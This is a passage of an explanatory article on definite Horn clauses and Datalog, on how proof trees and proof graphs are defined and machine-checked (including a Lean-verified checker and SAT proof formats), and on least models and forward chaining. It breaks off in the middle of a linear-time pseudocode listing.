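# Definite Horn clauses and machine-checkable proof trees

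## What is a definite Horn clause?

A definite Horn clause is a sentence of formal logic with exactly one conclusion and zero or more conditions, none of them negated. An example is "Anna is a resident of Portugal if she lives in Porto and Porto is a city of Portugal." The programming language Prolog and the database language Datalog are based on this form, and since the 1970s people have used it to write knowledge as rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. The restricted form excludes a good deal of ordinary reasoning, but it means that every conclusion has a proof tree, a record of the steps behind it that a short program can check.

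### An example in words and in symbols

Anna lives in Porto. Porto is a city of Portugal, and the official language of Portugal is Portuguese. Suppose also that anyone who lives in a city of some country is a resident of that country, and that any resident of a country speaks its official language. Does it follow that Anna speaks Portuguese? It does. (The last rule is false of plenty of real people, recent arrivals for a start. That is a fault in the rule and makes no difference to what follows from it.)

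In symbols:

```
lives_in(anna, porto)
city_of(porto, portugal)
official_language(portugal, portuguese)

R1:  resident_of(X,C) ← lives_in(X,T), city_of(T,C)
R2:  speaks(X,L) ← resident_of(X,C), official_language(C,L)
```

The lower-case words inside the brackets are constants, which each name one particular thing. The capital letters are variables, which can stand for anything. Constants and variables are both terms. `lives_in`, `city_of` and the others are relations (called "predicates" in many textbooks). A relation applied to the right number of terms is an atom, the smallest expression that can be true or false. An atom with no variables is a ground atom. The order of the terms matters, so whoever writes the clauses has to choose an order and use it consistently. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) uses `father(bob, john)` for "John is the father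 of Bob", which a newcomer could easily read as "Bob is the father of John".

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The atom to the left of the arrow is the head of the clause, and the list to the right is its body. A definite clause with at least one condition is a rule. One with no conditions and no variables is a fact, so the example has three facts and two rules.

A rule holds for all values of its variables. Logicians make this explicit with the universal quantifier ∀, "for all", and R1 in full is

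```
∀X ∀T ∀C ( lives_in(X,T) ∧ city_of(T,C) → resident_of(X,C) )
```

where ∧ is "and" and → is implication, "if … then". The quantifiers reach only to the end of their own clause, so the X in R1 has no connection with the X in R2. The variable T is a little different from the other two, since it occurs in the body of R1 and not in the head. Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, points out that such a variable reads more naturally as "there is": X is a resident of C if there is some T such that X lives in T and T is a city of C. The two readings are logically equivalent.

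To use a rule on particular people and places, one replaces each variable with a constant, the same constant wherever that variable occurs. This is grounding, and the result is a ground rule. With X as `anna`, T as `porto` and C as `portugal`, R1 becomes

```
resident_of(anna, portugal) ← lives_in(anna, porto), city_of(porto, portugal)
```

Both conditions are among the facts, so the head follows. R2 with X as `anna`, C as `portugal` and L as `portuguese` then gives `speaks(anna, portuguese)`. The example has four constants and each rule has three variables, so there are 64 ground rules for R1 and 64 for R2. Only two of these 128 rules derive anything. Most of the others are nonsense, like the one with `lives_in(porto, portuguese)` in its body, but they are harmless because a rule establishes its head only when all its conditions hold.

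### The same clause as a disjunction

The word "clause" comes from another way of writing the same sentence. An implication "if p then q" is false in one case only, where p is true and q is false. "Not p, or q" is false in that case and no other, so the two are equivalent. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", a ground instance of R1 goes through these steps:

```
lives_in(anna,porto) ∧ city_of(porto,portugal) → resident_of(anna,portugal)
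¬( lives_in(anna,porto) ∧ city_of(porto,portugal) ) ∨ resident_of(anna,portugal)
¬lives_in(anna,porto) ∨ ¬city_of(porto,portugal) ∨ resident_of(anna,portugal)
```

The last step uses the equivalence between "not both" and "not the one or not the other". The result is a disjunction, a string of alternatives joined by "or", in which exactly one atom, the original head, is not negated. The same steps work for any number of conditions. A fact has no conditions, so only the head remains.

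A clause is a disjunction of atoms and negated atoms. *Reasoning with Horn Clauses* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) defines a Horn clause as a clause with at most one unnegated atom, and a definite Horn clause as a clause with exactly one.

| Unnegated atoms | Kind of clause | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one | definite Horn clause | `resident_of(X,C) ∨ ¬lives_in(X,T) ∨ ¬city_of(T,C)` |
| none | goal clause (Horn, but not definite) | `¬speaks(anna,L)` |
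| two or more | not a Horn clause | `speaks(anna,dutch) ∨ speaks(anna,french)` |

A goal clause expresses a question as a denial. `¬speaks(anna,L)`, with L universally quantified, means "there is no language that Anna speaks". Kowalski describes a goal clause as a denial that the goal has a solution, and so as a challenge to refute the denial by finding one. Here L = `portuguese` refutes the denial and also answers the question "What does Anna speak?"

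### What the form leaves out

First-order logic is the standard logic of relations between things, and it lets "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" nest in any order. Definite clauses are a small part of it. Extensions can restore everything omitted, but they increase computing time or make the meaning less clear. The plain form has three restrictions.

The head of a definite clause cannot contain "or". "A resident of Belgium speaks Dutch or French" would need two atoms on the left of the arrow, and no set of definite clauses expresses it. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) gives the simplest case, p(a) ∨ p(b), which has two unnegated atoms and so falls outside Horn logic. The body can contain "or", because a rule such as "X is a resident of C if X lives in a city of C or in a village of C" splits into two rules with the same head. Krötzsch calls this syntactic sugar in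 the lecture notes *Modern Datalog*, and the same goes for "and" in a head, which splits into one rule for each conclusion.

There is no negated atom. "Two people can converse if they both speak some language" is fine:

```
can_converse(X,Y) ← speaks(X,L), speaks(Y,L)
```

"A resident who does not speak the official language needs an interpreter" is not a definite Horn clause, because "does not speak" is a negated condition. If "not" has its ordinary logical meaning, this rule is excluded for the same reason as rules with "or" in the conclusion. Rewriting it as a disjunction removes the negation from that condition, so the clause has two unnegated atoms, "the resident speaks the language" and "the resident needs an interpreter". Krötzsch gives the example of two rules, "a human who is not an adult is underage" and "a human who is not underage is an adult". As implications in first-order logic,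 both mean that every human is underage or an adult. A rule with a negated head, such as "No newborn speaks any language", becomes a disjunction with no unnegated atoms, which is a Horn clause but not a definite one.

The head of a definite Horn clause cannot contain "there exists", although the body can in effect contain one, as in R1. The converse, "every resident of a country lives in some city of it", is forbidden because its conclusion is about a city that cannot be named in the rule. Database researchers often want such rules. *Datalog+/-* (Calì, Gottlob and colleagues, 2010) describes a family of languages that allows them but restricts the syntax in other ways so that a computer can always work out the answer.

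### Datalog and function symbols

All the terms so far have been constants or variables. Definite clauses in general may also contain function symbols, which build new terms out of old ones. If `mother` is a function symbol, `mother(anna)` is a term that names a person, and one can write

```
person(mother(X)) ← person(X)
```

This rule yields `person(mother(anna))` from `person(anna)`, then `person(mother(mother(anna)))`, and so on without end. Nested terms can also encode lists and other data structures, and Kowalski notes that definite clauses with function symbols can express whatever a Turing machine can compute. Whether an atom follows from a set of such clauses is therefore undecidable, meaning that no program can give the correct answer for every set of clauses and every atom.

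Datalog is the language of definite clauses without function symbols. The example is a Datalog program with five relations, each taking two terms, and four constants, so its vocabulary allows 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 ground atoms. Applying the rules can therefore produce at most 80 different conclusions, and the process must stop. Rules may still be recursive, with the same relation in head and body, as in the rule that an ancestor of one's parent is also one's own ancestor.

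Ceri and colleagues add two safety conditions. Facts must be ground, and every variable in the head of a rule must also occur in its body. The clause `speaks(X, portuguese)`, with no body, would mean that everything speaks Portuguese. It is a definite clause, but it breaks the safety conditions. The problem is that "everything" has no fixed extent. X could range over the constants that occur in the data, but then, as Krötzsch observes, adding a new name in an unrelated place could change the conclusions.

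Datalog developed around databases, and its users normally separate the stored relations (here `lives_in`, `city_of` and `official_language`) from the ones that rules define (`resident_of` and `speaks`). The order of the clauses doesn't affect the result in Datalog, but it can in Prolog. The language is small but has practical uses. For example, Krötzsch cites an analysis of health records that applied 174 rules to 293 million facts.

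### What follows, and what is merely missing

An interpretation specifies which atoms are true. For definite clauses, it is enough to consider interpretations in which every constant stands for itself, so an interpretation is just the set of ground atoms that are true in it. An interpretation is a model of a set of clauses if it makes all of them true, meaning that it contains the facts and, whenever it contains the body of a ground rule, it also contains the head. A ground atom follows from the clauses, or is a logical consequence of them, if it is true in every model of them.

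The smallest model of the example contains five atoms, which are the three facts, `resident_of(anna, portugal)` and `speaks(anna, portuguese)`. Every other model also contains these five, so they are exactly the atoms that follow from the clauses. An atom is true in a model of this kind only if it is true in all the others too. Makowsky uses such models in *Why Horn Formulas Matter in Computer Science* to explain why Horn formulas keep turning up in databases, data types and programming.

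The set of all 80 atoms is the other extreme. It includes absurd atoms, such as "Porto speaks Anna", but it is still a model because a definite clause is always true when every atom is true. Definite clauses therefore cannot contradict one another, and no collection of them entails that an atom is false.

A proof method is sound if it proves only logical consequences, and complete if it proves all of them. The method used on Anna, matching the body of a rule against known facts and then adding the head, is sound and complete for ground atoms in Datalog. Ceri and colleagues state this as a theorem.

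Much of the data for such rules comes from knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each relate two things. It can be drawn as a network, with the things as nodes and the relations as labelled edges. The three facts about Anna make a path from `anna` to `porto` to `portugal` to `portuguese`, and R1 adds a shortcut from `anna` to `portugal`. Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues report in *Machine Knowledge* (2021) that public knowledge graphs, such as Wikidata, hold millions of entities and billions of statements. Some facts do not fit on a single edge. Weikum and colleagues give the example of Bob Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds, which has start and end years as well as two spouses.

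`speaks(anna, english)` cannot be derived from the example. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that is neither in the data nor derivable from it is false, so Anna does not speak English. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown whether she does. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, because a train that is not listed does not run. It is usually wrong for a knowledge graph, because most of what is true about most people has not been recorded. First-order logic by itself fits the open-world assumption because, as Krötzsch remarks, one can never use it to conclude that an atom is false. People who use Datalog, however, usually take the derived facts to be the only true ones. The choice of assumption does not affect which atoms can be derived from definite clauses, only whether the others are treated as false or unknown.

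### Where the form came from

Horn clauses are named after the logician Alfred Horn. Horn (1951), in *On sentences which are true of direct unions of algebras*, studied a problem that Alfred Tarski had suggested in a 1947 seminar, which was to find the sentences that are true of a direct union whenever they are true of every factor. A direct union (now usually "direct product") combines several algebras into one whose elements are tuples, with one entry from each algebra. The sentence "if xy = 0 then x = 0 or y = 0" is true of the integers but not of pairs of integers, because (1,0) times (0,1) is (0,0). It fails because of the "or" in its conclusion. If the conclusion is a single equation instead, the sentence remains true of the product, because conditions that hold for the tuples hold in every entry, so the conclusion holds in every entry and therefore for the tuples.

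Programmers arrived at the same form two decades later without knowing this work. In Marseille, Alain Colmerauer's group was building a system to answer questions in ordinary language, and it used a simplified version of an existing theorem-proving method to make deductions. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the group had not heard of Horn clauses, and Robert Kowalski recognised that their simplification was legitimate for such clauses. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988) dates the first Prolog system, designed by Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel, to the summer of 1972. Kowalski and Maarten van Emden worked out the semantics of Horn-clause programs the following year and published it in 1976.

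## What is a proof tree, and how does a machine check one?

A proof tree lays out the steps by which an atom follows from the facts. The atom stands at the root, which computer scientists draw at the top. If a rule derives an atom, the conditions of that rule stand directly below it as its children. Nodes without children are leaves, and they hold facts. Here is the tree for Anna, with the reason for each node on the right:

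```
speaks(anna, portuguese)                         R2
├── resident_of(anna, portugal)                  R1
│   ├── lives_in(anna, porto)                    fact
│   └── city_of(porto, portugal)                 fact
└── official_language(portugal, portuguese)      fact
```

The definition is recursive:

1. A fact by itself is a proof tree with one node.
2. Take a ground rule `A ← B1, …, Bn` and a proof tree for each of its conditions. Placing A above the roots of those n trees gives a proof tree for A.

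Nothing else is a proof tree. The height of a tree is the number of steps from its root to its most distant leaf. A fact has height 0, the subtree for `resident_of(anna, portugal)` has height 1, and the whole tree has height 2. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) defines the set of all proof trees by height, starting from the stored facts and adding taller trees level by level.

An atom can have more than one proof tree. If Anna also had a home in Lisbon, there would be a second way to derive that she is a resident of Portugal. Recursive rules can give infinitely many trees. Suppose the rule is `married(X,Y) ← married(Y,X)` and the fact is `married(bob, sara)`. The fact alone is a proof tree for `married(bob, sara)`. Applying the rule twice swaps the names and swaps them back, which gives a second tree that ends in the same fact. Applying it four times gives a third, and so on. The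 longer trees are unnecessary but valid, and any one valid tree is enough to prove the atom.

### Why the root is true in every model

An atom follows from the facts and rules if every model of them contains it, so a proof tree establishes its root only if every model contains that root. The proof that this always holds is by induction on the height of the tree. It handles trees of height 0 directly, then trees of any greater height, assuming the claim holds for all shorter trees.

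Let M be any model of the facts and rules.

*Height 0.* The tree is a single fact. M contains all the facts, so it contains the root.

If the tree has height h > 0, its root A has children B1, …, Bn, and `A ← B1, …, Bn` is a ground rule. Each child's subtree has height less than h, so by assumption M contains every child. M satisfies the rules, so it also contains A.

In Anna's case, any model contains the three leaves. It obeys R1, so it contains `resident_of(anna, portugal)`, and it obeys R2, so it contains `speaks(anna, portuguese)`. *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* (Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) gives the same induction in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write machine-checkable mathematical proofs.

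If a tree satisfies the definition, its root follows, even if a buggy program produced the tree or someone guessed it. Conversely, every atom true in all models has a proof tree, but relying on a tree you already have does not require this.

### The checking procedure

A checker is a program that takes a finished tree, together with the facts and the rules, and accepts or rejects it. At a leaf it looks up the atom among the facts. At any other node it has to decide whether the step is an instance of some rule. The node and its children already form a ground rule, such as

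```
resident_of(anna, portugal) ← lives_in(anna, porto), city_of(porto, portugal)
```

and the question is whether replacing the variables of R1, or of some other rule, with constants gives exactly this. The checker reads the rule from left to right, starting with the head, and notes the value of each variable when it first meets it. Such a value is a binding.

```
check(node):
    if the node has no children:
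        accept if the node is one of the facts, otherwise reject
    if no rule matches the node and its children:
        reject
    accept if check accepts every child, otherwise reject

match(rule, node, children):
    fail unless the rule has as many conditions as there are children
    pair the head with the node, and each condition with the child in the same place
    for each pair, from left to right:
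        fail unless both have the same relation
        for each term of the rule's atom and the constant opposite it:
            a constant:           fail unless the two are equal
            an unbound variable:  bind it to the constant
            a bound variable:     fail unless its value equals the constant
    succeed
```

At the root of Anna's tree, the match with R2 runs as follows.

| Atom in R2 | Atom in the tree | Result |
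| --- | --- | --- |
| `speaks(X,L)` | `speaks(anna, portuguese)` | X = `anna`, L = `portuguese` |
| `resident_of(X,C)` | `resident_of(anna, portugal)` | X agrees, C = `portugal` |
| `official_language(C,L)` | `official_language(portugal, portuguese)` | C and L agree |

The match succeeds, and the checker moves on to the children. At `resident_of(anna, portugal)` it starts again with no bindings, because R1 has its own variables. The head gives X = `anna` and C = `portugal`, the condition `lives_in(X,T)` gives T = `porto`, and `city_of(T,C)` agrees with the values of T and C. The three remaining nodes are leaves, and all of them are among the facts, so the checker accepts the tree.

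Now suppose the facts also include `lives_in(bruno, porto)`, and the tree has this atom in place of `lives_in(anna, porto)`. Every leaf is still a fact, so checking only the leaves would not find the error. Matching the head of R1 binds X to `anna`, but the first condition would need X to be `bruno`, so the match fails. No other rule has `resident_of` in its head, so the checker rejects the tree.

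A tree can also be invalid only because of its leaves. If the two lower leaves are `lives_in(anna, faro)` and `city_of(faro, portugal)`, R1 matches with T = `faro`. The checker still rejects the tree because neither atom is among the facts, even though Faro is a city in Portugal.

Each step in the tree must match a rule exactly. One of Tantow and colleagues' test files describes a chain of edges from a to b to c to d, where `trans(X,Y)` means that some path leads from X to Y. The rule for joining two paths has two conditions, but the node `trans(a,d)` in the file has three children: `trans(a,b)`, `trans(b,d)` and a superfluous `trans(a,c)`. All three are true and the conclusion follows from the first two, but the checker rejects the step because no rule has those three conditions. The checker also expects the children in the same order as the rule's conditions. Tantow and colleagues know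 of no engine that outputs them in a different order.

### Why checking needs no search

To find out whether Anna is a resident of Portugal, a program that has only the facts and the rules must search for a suitable town, because the question does not fix the value of T in R1. A real database may list thousands of towns. If several rules have `resident_of` in the head, the program may also try some that do not lead to a proof.

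The tree records the outcome of all these choices, including the town, so the checker binds T to `porto` when it reaches the town in the tree. It does one lookup for each leaf and looks for one matching rule at each other node, without ever listing the example's 128 ground rules. Each match takes a single pass over a handful of terms.

Some engines don't record which rule they used at each step, so the checker has to find it. Tantow and colleagues index the rules by the relations in them, listed in order of appearance, and the checker tries only the rules filed under the list that matches the step. For example, R1 is filed under `resident_of`, `lives_in`, `city_of`. If two rules match, either justifies the step, so it doesn't matter which one the engine used.

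The difference between finding a proof tree and checking one is largest when the clauses contain function symbols, because it is then undecidable whether an atom follows from them. Checking a finished tree is still routine, although the checker has to match nested terms. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) makes the same observation about mathematics in general: no algorithm can decide which statements are provable, but an algorithm can decide whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement.

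How much searching a checker has to do depends on how much detail the proof contains. SAT solvers provide a good example. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a set of variable-free clauses true together, and these clauses can have any number of unnegated atoms. If there is no such way, the solver can output a proof, a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which is always false. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a case with four clauses and a proof of two steps:

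```
1.  x ∨ y
2.  x ∨ ¬y
3.  ¬x ∨ y
4.  ¬x ∨ ¬y
5.  x           hint: 1, 2
6.  (empty)     hint: 5, 3, 4
```

To check step 5, suppose that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. For step 6, clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false. The proof format DRAT omits the hints, so its checkers have to search for the clauses that lead to the contradiction. The LRAT format includes them, which removes the need to search. In a Datalog proof tree, the children of a node are the equivalent of these hints, because they are exactly the atoms that the step uses.

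### Checking the answer instead of the program

Proof trees are one case of a general method. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces a certificate with every output. The certificate is an easily checked proof that the output is correct. A separate checker takes the input, the output and the certificate. If it rejects them, the output may still be correct and only the certificate wrong, but the user discards the output either way.

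Their introductory example is a program that decides whether a network is bipartite, meaning that its nodes can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. A conventional program answers yes or no, and the user has to believe it. A certifying program also supplies a colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed path with an odd number of edges if the answer is no. Colours would have to alternate along such a path, so after an odd number of edges the starting node would need the opposite colour. The user needs to understand why an odd closed path rules out a colouring, but need not know that every network without a colouring contains such a path. Similarly, someone who receives a proof tree relies on the induction on height, but need not know whether every consequence has a tree.

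This is useful for Datalog because the programs that apply rules to large databases, known as reasoning engines, rearrange and combine rules to save time, and these optimisations can go wrong. In *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines*, Zhang, Wang and Rigger (2024) compared the results of programs with and without optimisation across rules, and found 30 bugs in four mature engines. Most were crashes and error messages, which a user notices, but 13 were logic bugs, where the engine returns a wrong result. Such testing cannot show that no bugs are left.

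In mathematics, the de Bruijn criterion requires that a small independent program be able to check a system's proofs. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who created the pioneering proof-checking system Automath. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain that a proof may take up megabytes, but the checker is small enough for a mathematician or logician to inspect, and anyone with doubts can run a different checker. To meet the criterion, a system must store its proofs in full. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts it with a design in which a small kernel inside the system approves each step as it happens. That design doesn't have to store proofs, but if it doesn't, an outsider has no proof to check.

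The approach is well established among SAT solvers. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, report that the annual SAT competition has required entrants to output proofs for years. The checkers are short programs compared with the solvers, but they can still have bugs. Philipp found one that accepts the empty clause as a final step without any hints, and so accepts a "proof" that a consistent set of clauses is contradictory. Another, the widely used drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes −010 to mean −8 and finds a contradiction between a clause about variable 8 and a clause about variable 10. Nobody had proved either checker correct.

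### A verified checker for Datalog

Tantow and colleagues used Lean to write a Datalog checker and prove it correct. They considered proving a whole engine correct instead. Other researchers have built a few such engines in Rocq, another proof assistant. According to Tantow and colleagues, these prototypes cannot yet handle as much data as optimised engines, and one covers only part of the language. The optimised engines are large and change constantly, so a proof about one version would soon be out of date. Rewriting them in Lean would probably make them slower than the versions in C++ or Rust.

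A checker avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the engine works. It can check proofs from any engine that outputs them in the right format, and the engine runs at its usual speed. But the checker guarantees only the answers whose proofs it has checked, whereas verifying the engine would guarantee all its answers.

The Lean proofs connect the running program to the logic. They begin with two definitions of what follows from a set of facts and rules, one using models and one using proof trees, and show that the two agree. The next theorem shows that the matching function finds values for the variables whenever suitable values exist and fails otherwise. The main theorem about trees shows that the checker accepts every valid tree and rejects every invalid one. A simple additional check tests whether an engine has missed any conclusions, which is a separate problem and takes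 more computation.

The definition of a ground rule assumes a value for every variable of the language, and there may be infinitely many. The program records values only for the variables it has met. Hardly anyone would mention this difference on paper, but the Lean proof needs a separate theorem that fills in the missing values with an arbitrary constant.

### Trees that grow and graphs that do not

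A tree has to repeat a subproof wherever the proof uses it. Tantow and colleagues give an example in which this is disastrous. Here `edge` relates neighbouring points on a chain, and `trans` again means that a path leads from one point to another:

```
trans(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
trans(X,Z) ← t(X,Y), u(X,Y), edge(Y,Z)
t(X,Y) ← trans(X,Y)
u(X,Y) ← trans(X,Y)
```

The relations `t` and `u` are copies of `trans`. To prove that a path leads from point 0 to point 20, the second rule needs both `t(0,19)` and `u(0,19)`, and each of these needs a proof of `trans(0,19)`. The tree therefore contains that proof twice. Each copy contains two proofs of `trans(0,18)`, and so on down the chain. If N(k) is the number of nodes in the tree for a chain of k edges, then

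```
N(1) = 2
N(k) = 2·N(k−1) + 4
```

where the 4 counts the root, the `t` atom, the `u` atom and the last edge. The solution is N(k) = 3·2^k − 4, which for 20 edges comes to 3,145,724 nodes. Only 78 different atoms occur in all of them.

A proof graph stores each atom once and lets any number of steps refer to it. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) describes how to unravel such a graph into an ordinary proof tree by copying each shared part wherever it is used. The tree has the same root and the same facts at its leaves, so sharing does not weaken the proof.

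In a proof graph, unlike a proof tree, an atom can support itself. With the earlier rule `married(X,Y) ← married(Y,X)`, a graph could have `married(anna, bruno)` rest on `married(bruno, anna)`, which rests on `married(anna, bruno)`. Both steps match the rule and there are no leaves to look up, so a checker that only examined each node separately would accept the graph. It would accept the same kind of proof for any two people. A checker must therefore also verify that the graph has no cycles.

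Tantow and colleagues support two graph formats. The unordered format lists each atom with its children, in any order. The checker starts at an atom, verifies the step there, and then follows the links to its children, their children and so on. It records the path from its starting point, and a link back to an atom on that path means there is a cycle. It also keeps a set of the atoms it has finished with, so that it never checks one twice. The correctness proof has to cover atoms that depend on a cycle without being part of it, because the checker must reject those too. Tantow and colleagues first considered tracking whether an atom lies on a cycle, but the induction did not work, so they tracked whether it depends on one instead.

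In the ordered format the atoms form a numbered list, and each may refer only to lower numbers. Anna's proof looks like this:

```
0   lives_in(anna, porto)                       []
1   city_of(porto, portugal)                    []
2   resident_of(anna, portugal)                 [0, 1]
3   official_language(portugal, portuguese)     []
4   speaks(anna, portuguese)                    [2, 3]
```

The references cannot form a cycle, because each atom refers only to atoms with smaller numbers. The checker goes through the list once, and by the time it reaches an atom, it has already verified everything the atom depends on. The authors expect the ordering to add little work for an engine, because an engine derives a rule's conditions before its head and could write the atoms in that order.

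### How long checking takes

Tantow and colleagues measured the size of the proof files and the time to check them on a mid-range laptop. The proofs came from Nemo, an engine that can trace its derivations. The first two rows of the table use the usual rules for paths, without the copies `t` and `u`. The third row is the example above. The last row uses GALEN, a medical ontology (a formal classification of medical terms). The rules produce more than 1.8 million facts from it, and the researchers picked 1,000 conclusions at random from the final classification.

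| Conclusions to check | Trees | Unordered graph | Ordered graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, on a chain of 1,000 edges | 320 KB, 0.1 s | 515 KB, 0.1 s | 320 KB, 0.1 s |
| 5,050, on a chain of 100 edges | 53 MB, 2.7 s | 1.7 MB, 0.2 s | 564 KB, 0.1 s |
| 1, with doubling, on a chain of 20 edges | 313 MB, 16 s | 16 KB, under 0.1 s | 12 KB, under 0.1 s |
| 1,000, from GALEN | 8.7 MB, 0.3 s | 9.9 MB, 0.4 s | 4.4 MB, 0.2 s |

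The ordered graph is at least as good as the other formats throughout, but on the medical data the choice of format hardly matters. The paper's explanation is that proofs in real applications are rarely very deep.

Checking is not always faster than deriving. On the chain of 1,000 edges, Nemo took 59 seconds and the check took 0.1 seconds, but Nemo derived every path on the chain while the check covered only one. On the doubling example, Nemo took less than 0.1 seconds and the tree checker took 16, because Nemo stores each atom once and the tree repeats them. Checking graphs instead of trees took no more than a few tenths of a second in any of the tests. The figures for Nemo exclude tracing, so they do not show how long it takes to produce the proofs.

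The authors suggest checking a sample of an engine's conclusions in everyday use and all of them in critical applications. The rarer the errors, the less assurance a sample provides. If 1 in 100 conclusions were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include an error. If 1 in 10,000 were wrong, a sample of the same size would miss every error about nine times in ten.

### What a pass guarantees

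When a correct checker accepts a proof tree, the root is true in every model of the rules and facts that the checker used. If those rules and facts are true, so is the root. This holds regardless of any optimisations or bugs in the engine that found the proof. The reader only has to trust the rules, the facts, the software that reads them in, and Lean itself.

The input files for Tantow and colleagues' prototype contain rules and proofs but no database, and the program treats every leaf as a given fact. The slides for their conference talk show the relevant code, in which the database's lookup function returns "true" for every atom. A tree that consists of the single node `speaks(anna, finnish)` would therefore pass. A pass means that the root follows from the rules and the leaves, and the user still has to compare the leaves with the data. Tantow and colleagues chose this design to make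 measuring speed easier, and they recommend listing the facts explicitly in serious use. Their correctness theorem already allows for a real database, so listing the facts would change only the input format.

A real lookup would still depend on how the facts got into the database. Suppose Anna moved away from Porto years ago, and a spreadsheet lists the dates she lived there, but the program that converts the spreadsheet ignores them. The database will then contain the false fact `lives_in(anna, porto)`, and even a perfect checker will accept the tree that rests on it. Tantow and colleagues place this problem outside the scope of their method.

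Many other kinds of solver cannot handle variables, so a separate program, a grounder, first turns the user's specification into one without variables. The solver's proof then applies to the grounder's output, which may not be equivalent to what the user wrote. Van Caudenberg and colleagues call this a trust gap, and built a grounder that records its steps for a checker. The Datalog checker does not depend on a grounder being correct because it compares every step with the original rules, variables included.

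Philipp describes how Sundance, a new solver for verifying programs, misread its input. Its input scripts can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. Given a script whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, it reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. A formally verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid for the problem as Sundance had read it. Philipp proposes that the checker read the original script with its own parser and accept a proof only if its assumptions are still in force there.

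## How is a proof found, and why is the search fast?

A program has to find a proof tree before a checker can check it. Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies the rules until nothing new appears. Backward chaining starts from the question and works back towards the facts. When the clauses have no variables, forward chaining takes time proportional to their total length, but no fast method is known for clauses of unrestricted form.

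### The least model

The smallest model of the example has five atoms. Every set of definite clauses has a smallest model, because the atoms that any two models share also form a model. Let M and N be models of the same clauses. Both contain the facts, so their intersection does too. If the intersection contains the body of a ground rule, then M and N both contain that body, so they both contain the head, and the head is in the intersection.

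The argument works for any number of models, and there is always at least one, the set of all ground atoms. The intersection of all the models is therefore also a model, called the least model. It contains exactly the atoms that are true in every model, which are the atoms that follow from the clauses.

The argument fails if a clause has an "or" in its conclusion. The clause `speaks(anna,dutch) ∨ speaks(anna,french)` has one model that contains only the Dutch atom and another that contains only the French one. Their intersection is empty, and the empty set is not a model of the clause.

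Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu (1995) point out in *Foundations of Databases* that this gives an algorithm, which they call inefficient: list the candidate sets, keep the models and intersect them. The example has 80 possible atoms. Every model must contain the three facts, so only the other 77 atoms can vary, which leaves 2^77 (about 1.5 × 10^23) sets to test.

It is much quicker to build the least model from below. For any set S of ground atoms, let T(S) contain the facts and the head of every ground rule whose body lies in S. Start with the facts and apply T repeatedly:

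```
stage 0    the three facts
stage 1    + resident_of(anna, portugal)
stage 2    + speaks(anna, portuguese)
stage 3    no change
```

A fixpoint is a set that T leaves unchanged. Each stage keeps all the atoms from the previous one, because a rule that applied once still applies when there are more atoms. Datalog has only finitely many ground atoms to add, so the stages must eventually reach a fixpoint.

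The last stage is the least model. Every model contains every stage, since it contains the facts and the head of every rule whose body it contains. The last stage is also a model. If it contained the body of a ground rule but not the head, applying T again would add the head, and the stage would not be the last. Van Emden and Kowalski proved this result in their 1976 paper, which also covers clauses with function symbols, where the stages may never end and the least model is their union.

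The example needs two rounds no matter how many people the database lists, because neither rule is recursive. With recursive rules, the number of rounds can depend on the data. Abiteboul and his co-authors trace the usual rules for paths on a chain of four edges. The first round adds four paths, the next adds three, then two, then one. A longer chain would take more rounds.

T can have fixpoints besides the least one. If a program consists of the rule `married(X,Y) ← married(Y,X)` and no facts, T leaves the set containing `married(anna,bruno)` and `married(bruno,anna)` unchanged. Each atom is derived only from the other, and a checker of proof graphs has to reject this circular proof. The least fixpoint is the empty set, so building up from the facts never produces the pair.

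### Every consequence has a proof tree

The stages also provide a proof tree for each atom in them. An atom at stage 0 is a fact, and its tree is a single node. An atom that first appears at a later stage is the head of a ground rule whose conditions all appeared earlier. Those conditions already have trees, and joining these trees under the new atom gives its proof tree.

The last stage contains every atom that follows from the clauses, so each of these atoms has a proof tree. Conversely, the root of a valid proof tree is true in every model. An atom therefore follows from the clauses exactly when it has a valid proof tree, and a program that searches for trees in the right way will find one for every such atom.

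Krötzsch states that the atoms that first appear at stage i are exactly those whose proof trees have a minimum height of i. For instance, `speaks(anna, portuguese)` first appears at stage 2, so it has no proof tree of height 1.

### Forward chaining with one counter per rule

Applying T literally wastes a lot of work because each round tests every rule again. Suppose 1,000 rules form a chain, `a2 ← a1`, `a3 ← a2` and so on, and the only fact is `a1`. Each round tests all 1,000 rules but adds only one atom, so deriving 1,000 conclusions takes about a million tests.

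William Dowling and Jean Gallier published a linear-time algorithm for clauses without variables in 1984. Researchers had already found similar algorithms in the 1970s for equivalent problems about grammars and databases. The idea is to count each rule's unmet conditions and process a rule only when one of its conditions comes true.

```
for each rule r:
    unmet[r] = number of conditions in r
queue = the facts
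known = empty set

while the queue is not empty:
    take the next atom a from the queue
    if a is not in known:
        add a to known
        for each rule r that has a as a condition:
            unmet[r] = unmet[r] − 1
            if unmet[r] = 0 and the head of r has no reason yet:
                reason[head of r] = r
                put the head of r in the queue
```

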